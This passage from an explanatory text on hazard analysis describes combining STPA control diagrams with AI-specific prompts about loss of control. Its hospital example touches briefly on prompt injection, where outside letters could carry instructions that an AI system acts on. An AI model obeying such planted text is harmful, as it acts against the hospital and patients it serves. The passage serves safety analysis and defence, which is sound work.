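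The two approaches can be combined. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) adds prompts about AI to STPA's general list of causes, so that an analyst who reaches a controller in the diagram also considers what can go wrong when it is an AI system. The prompts so far cover only systems with one controller and one process, not those with several AI agents.

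An analyst who draws the diagram and asks the four questions before opening any list is less likely to anchor on its categories. The analyst can then use the list as a check, looking for the place in the diagram where each relevant entry would arise. An entry with no such place suggests that the diagram lacks a controller, a command or a source of information. In the hospital, prompt injection would have no place in the diagram, so the analyst would add the people who write outside letters and ask the four questions about them.
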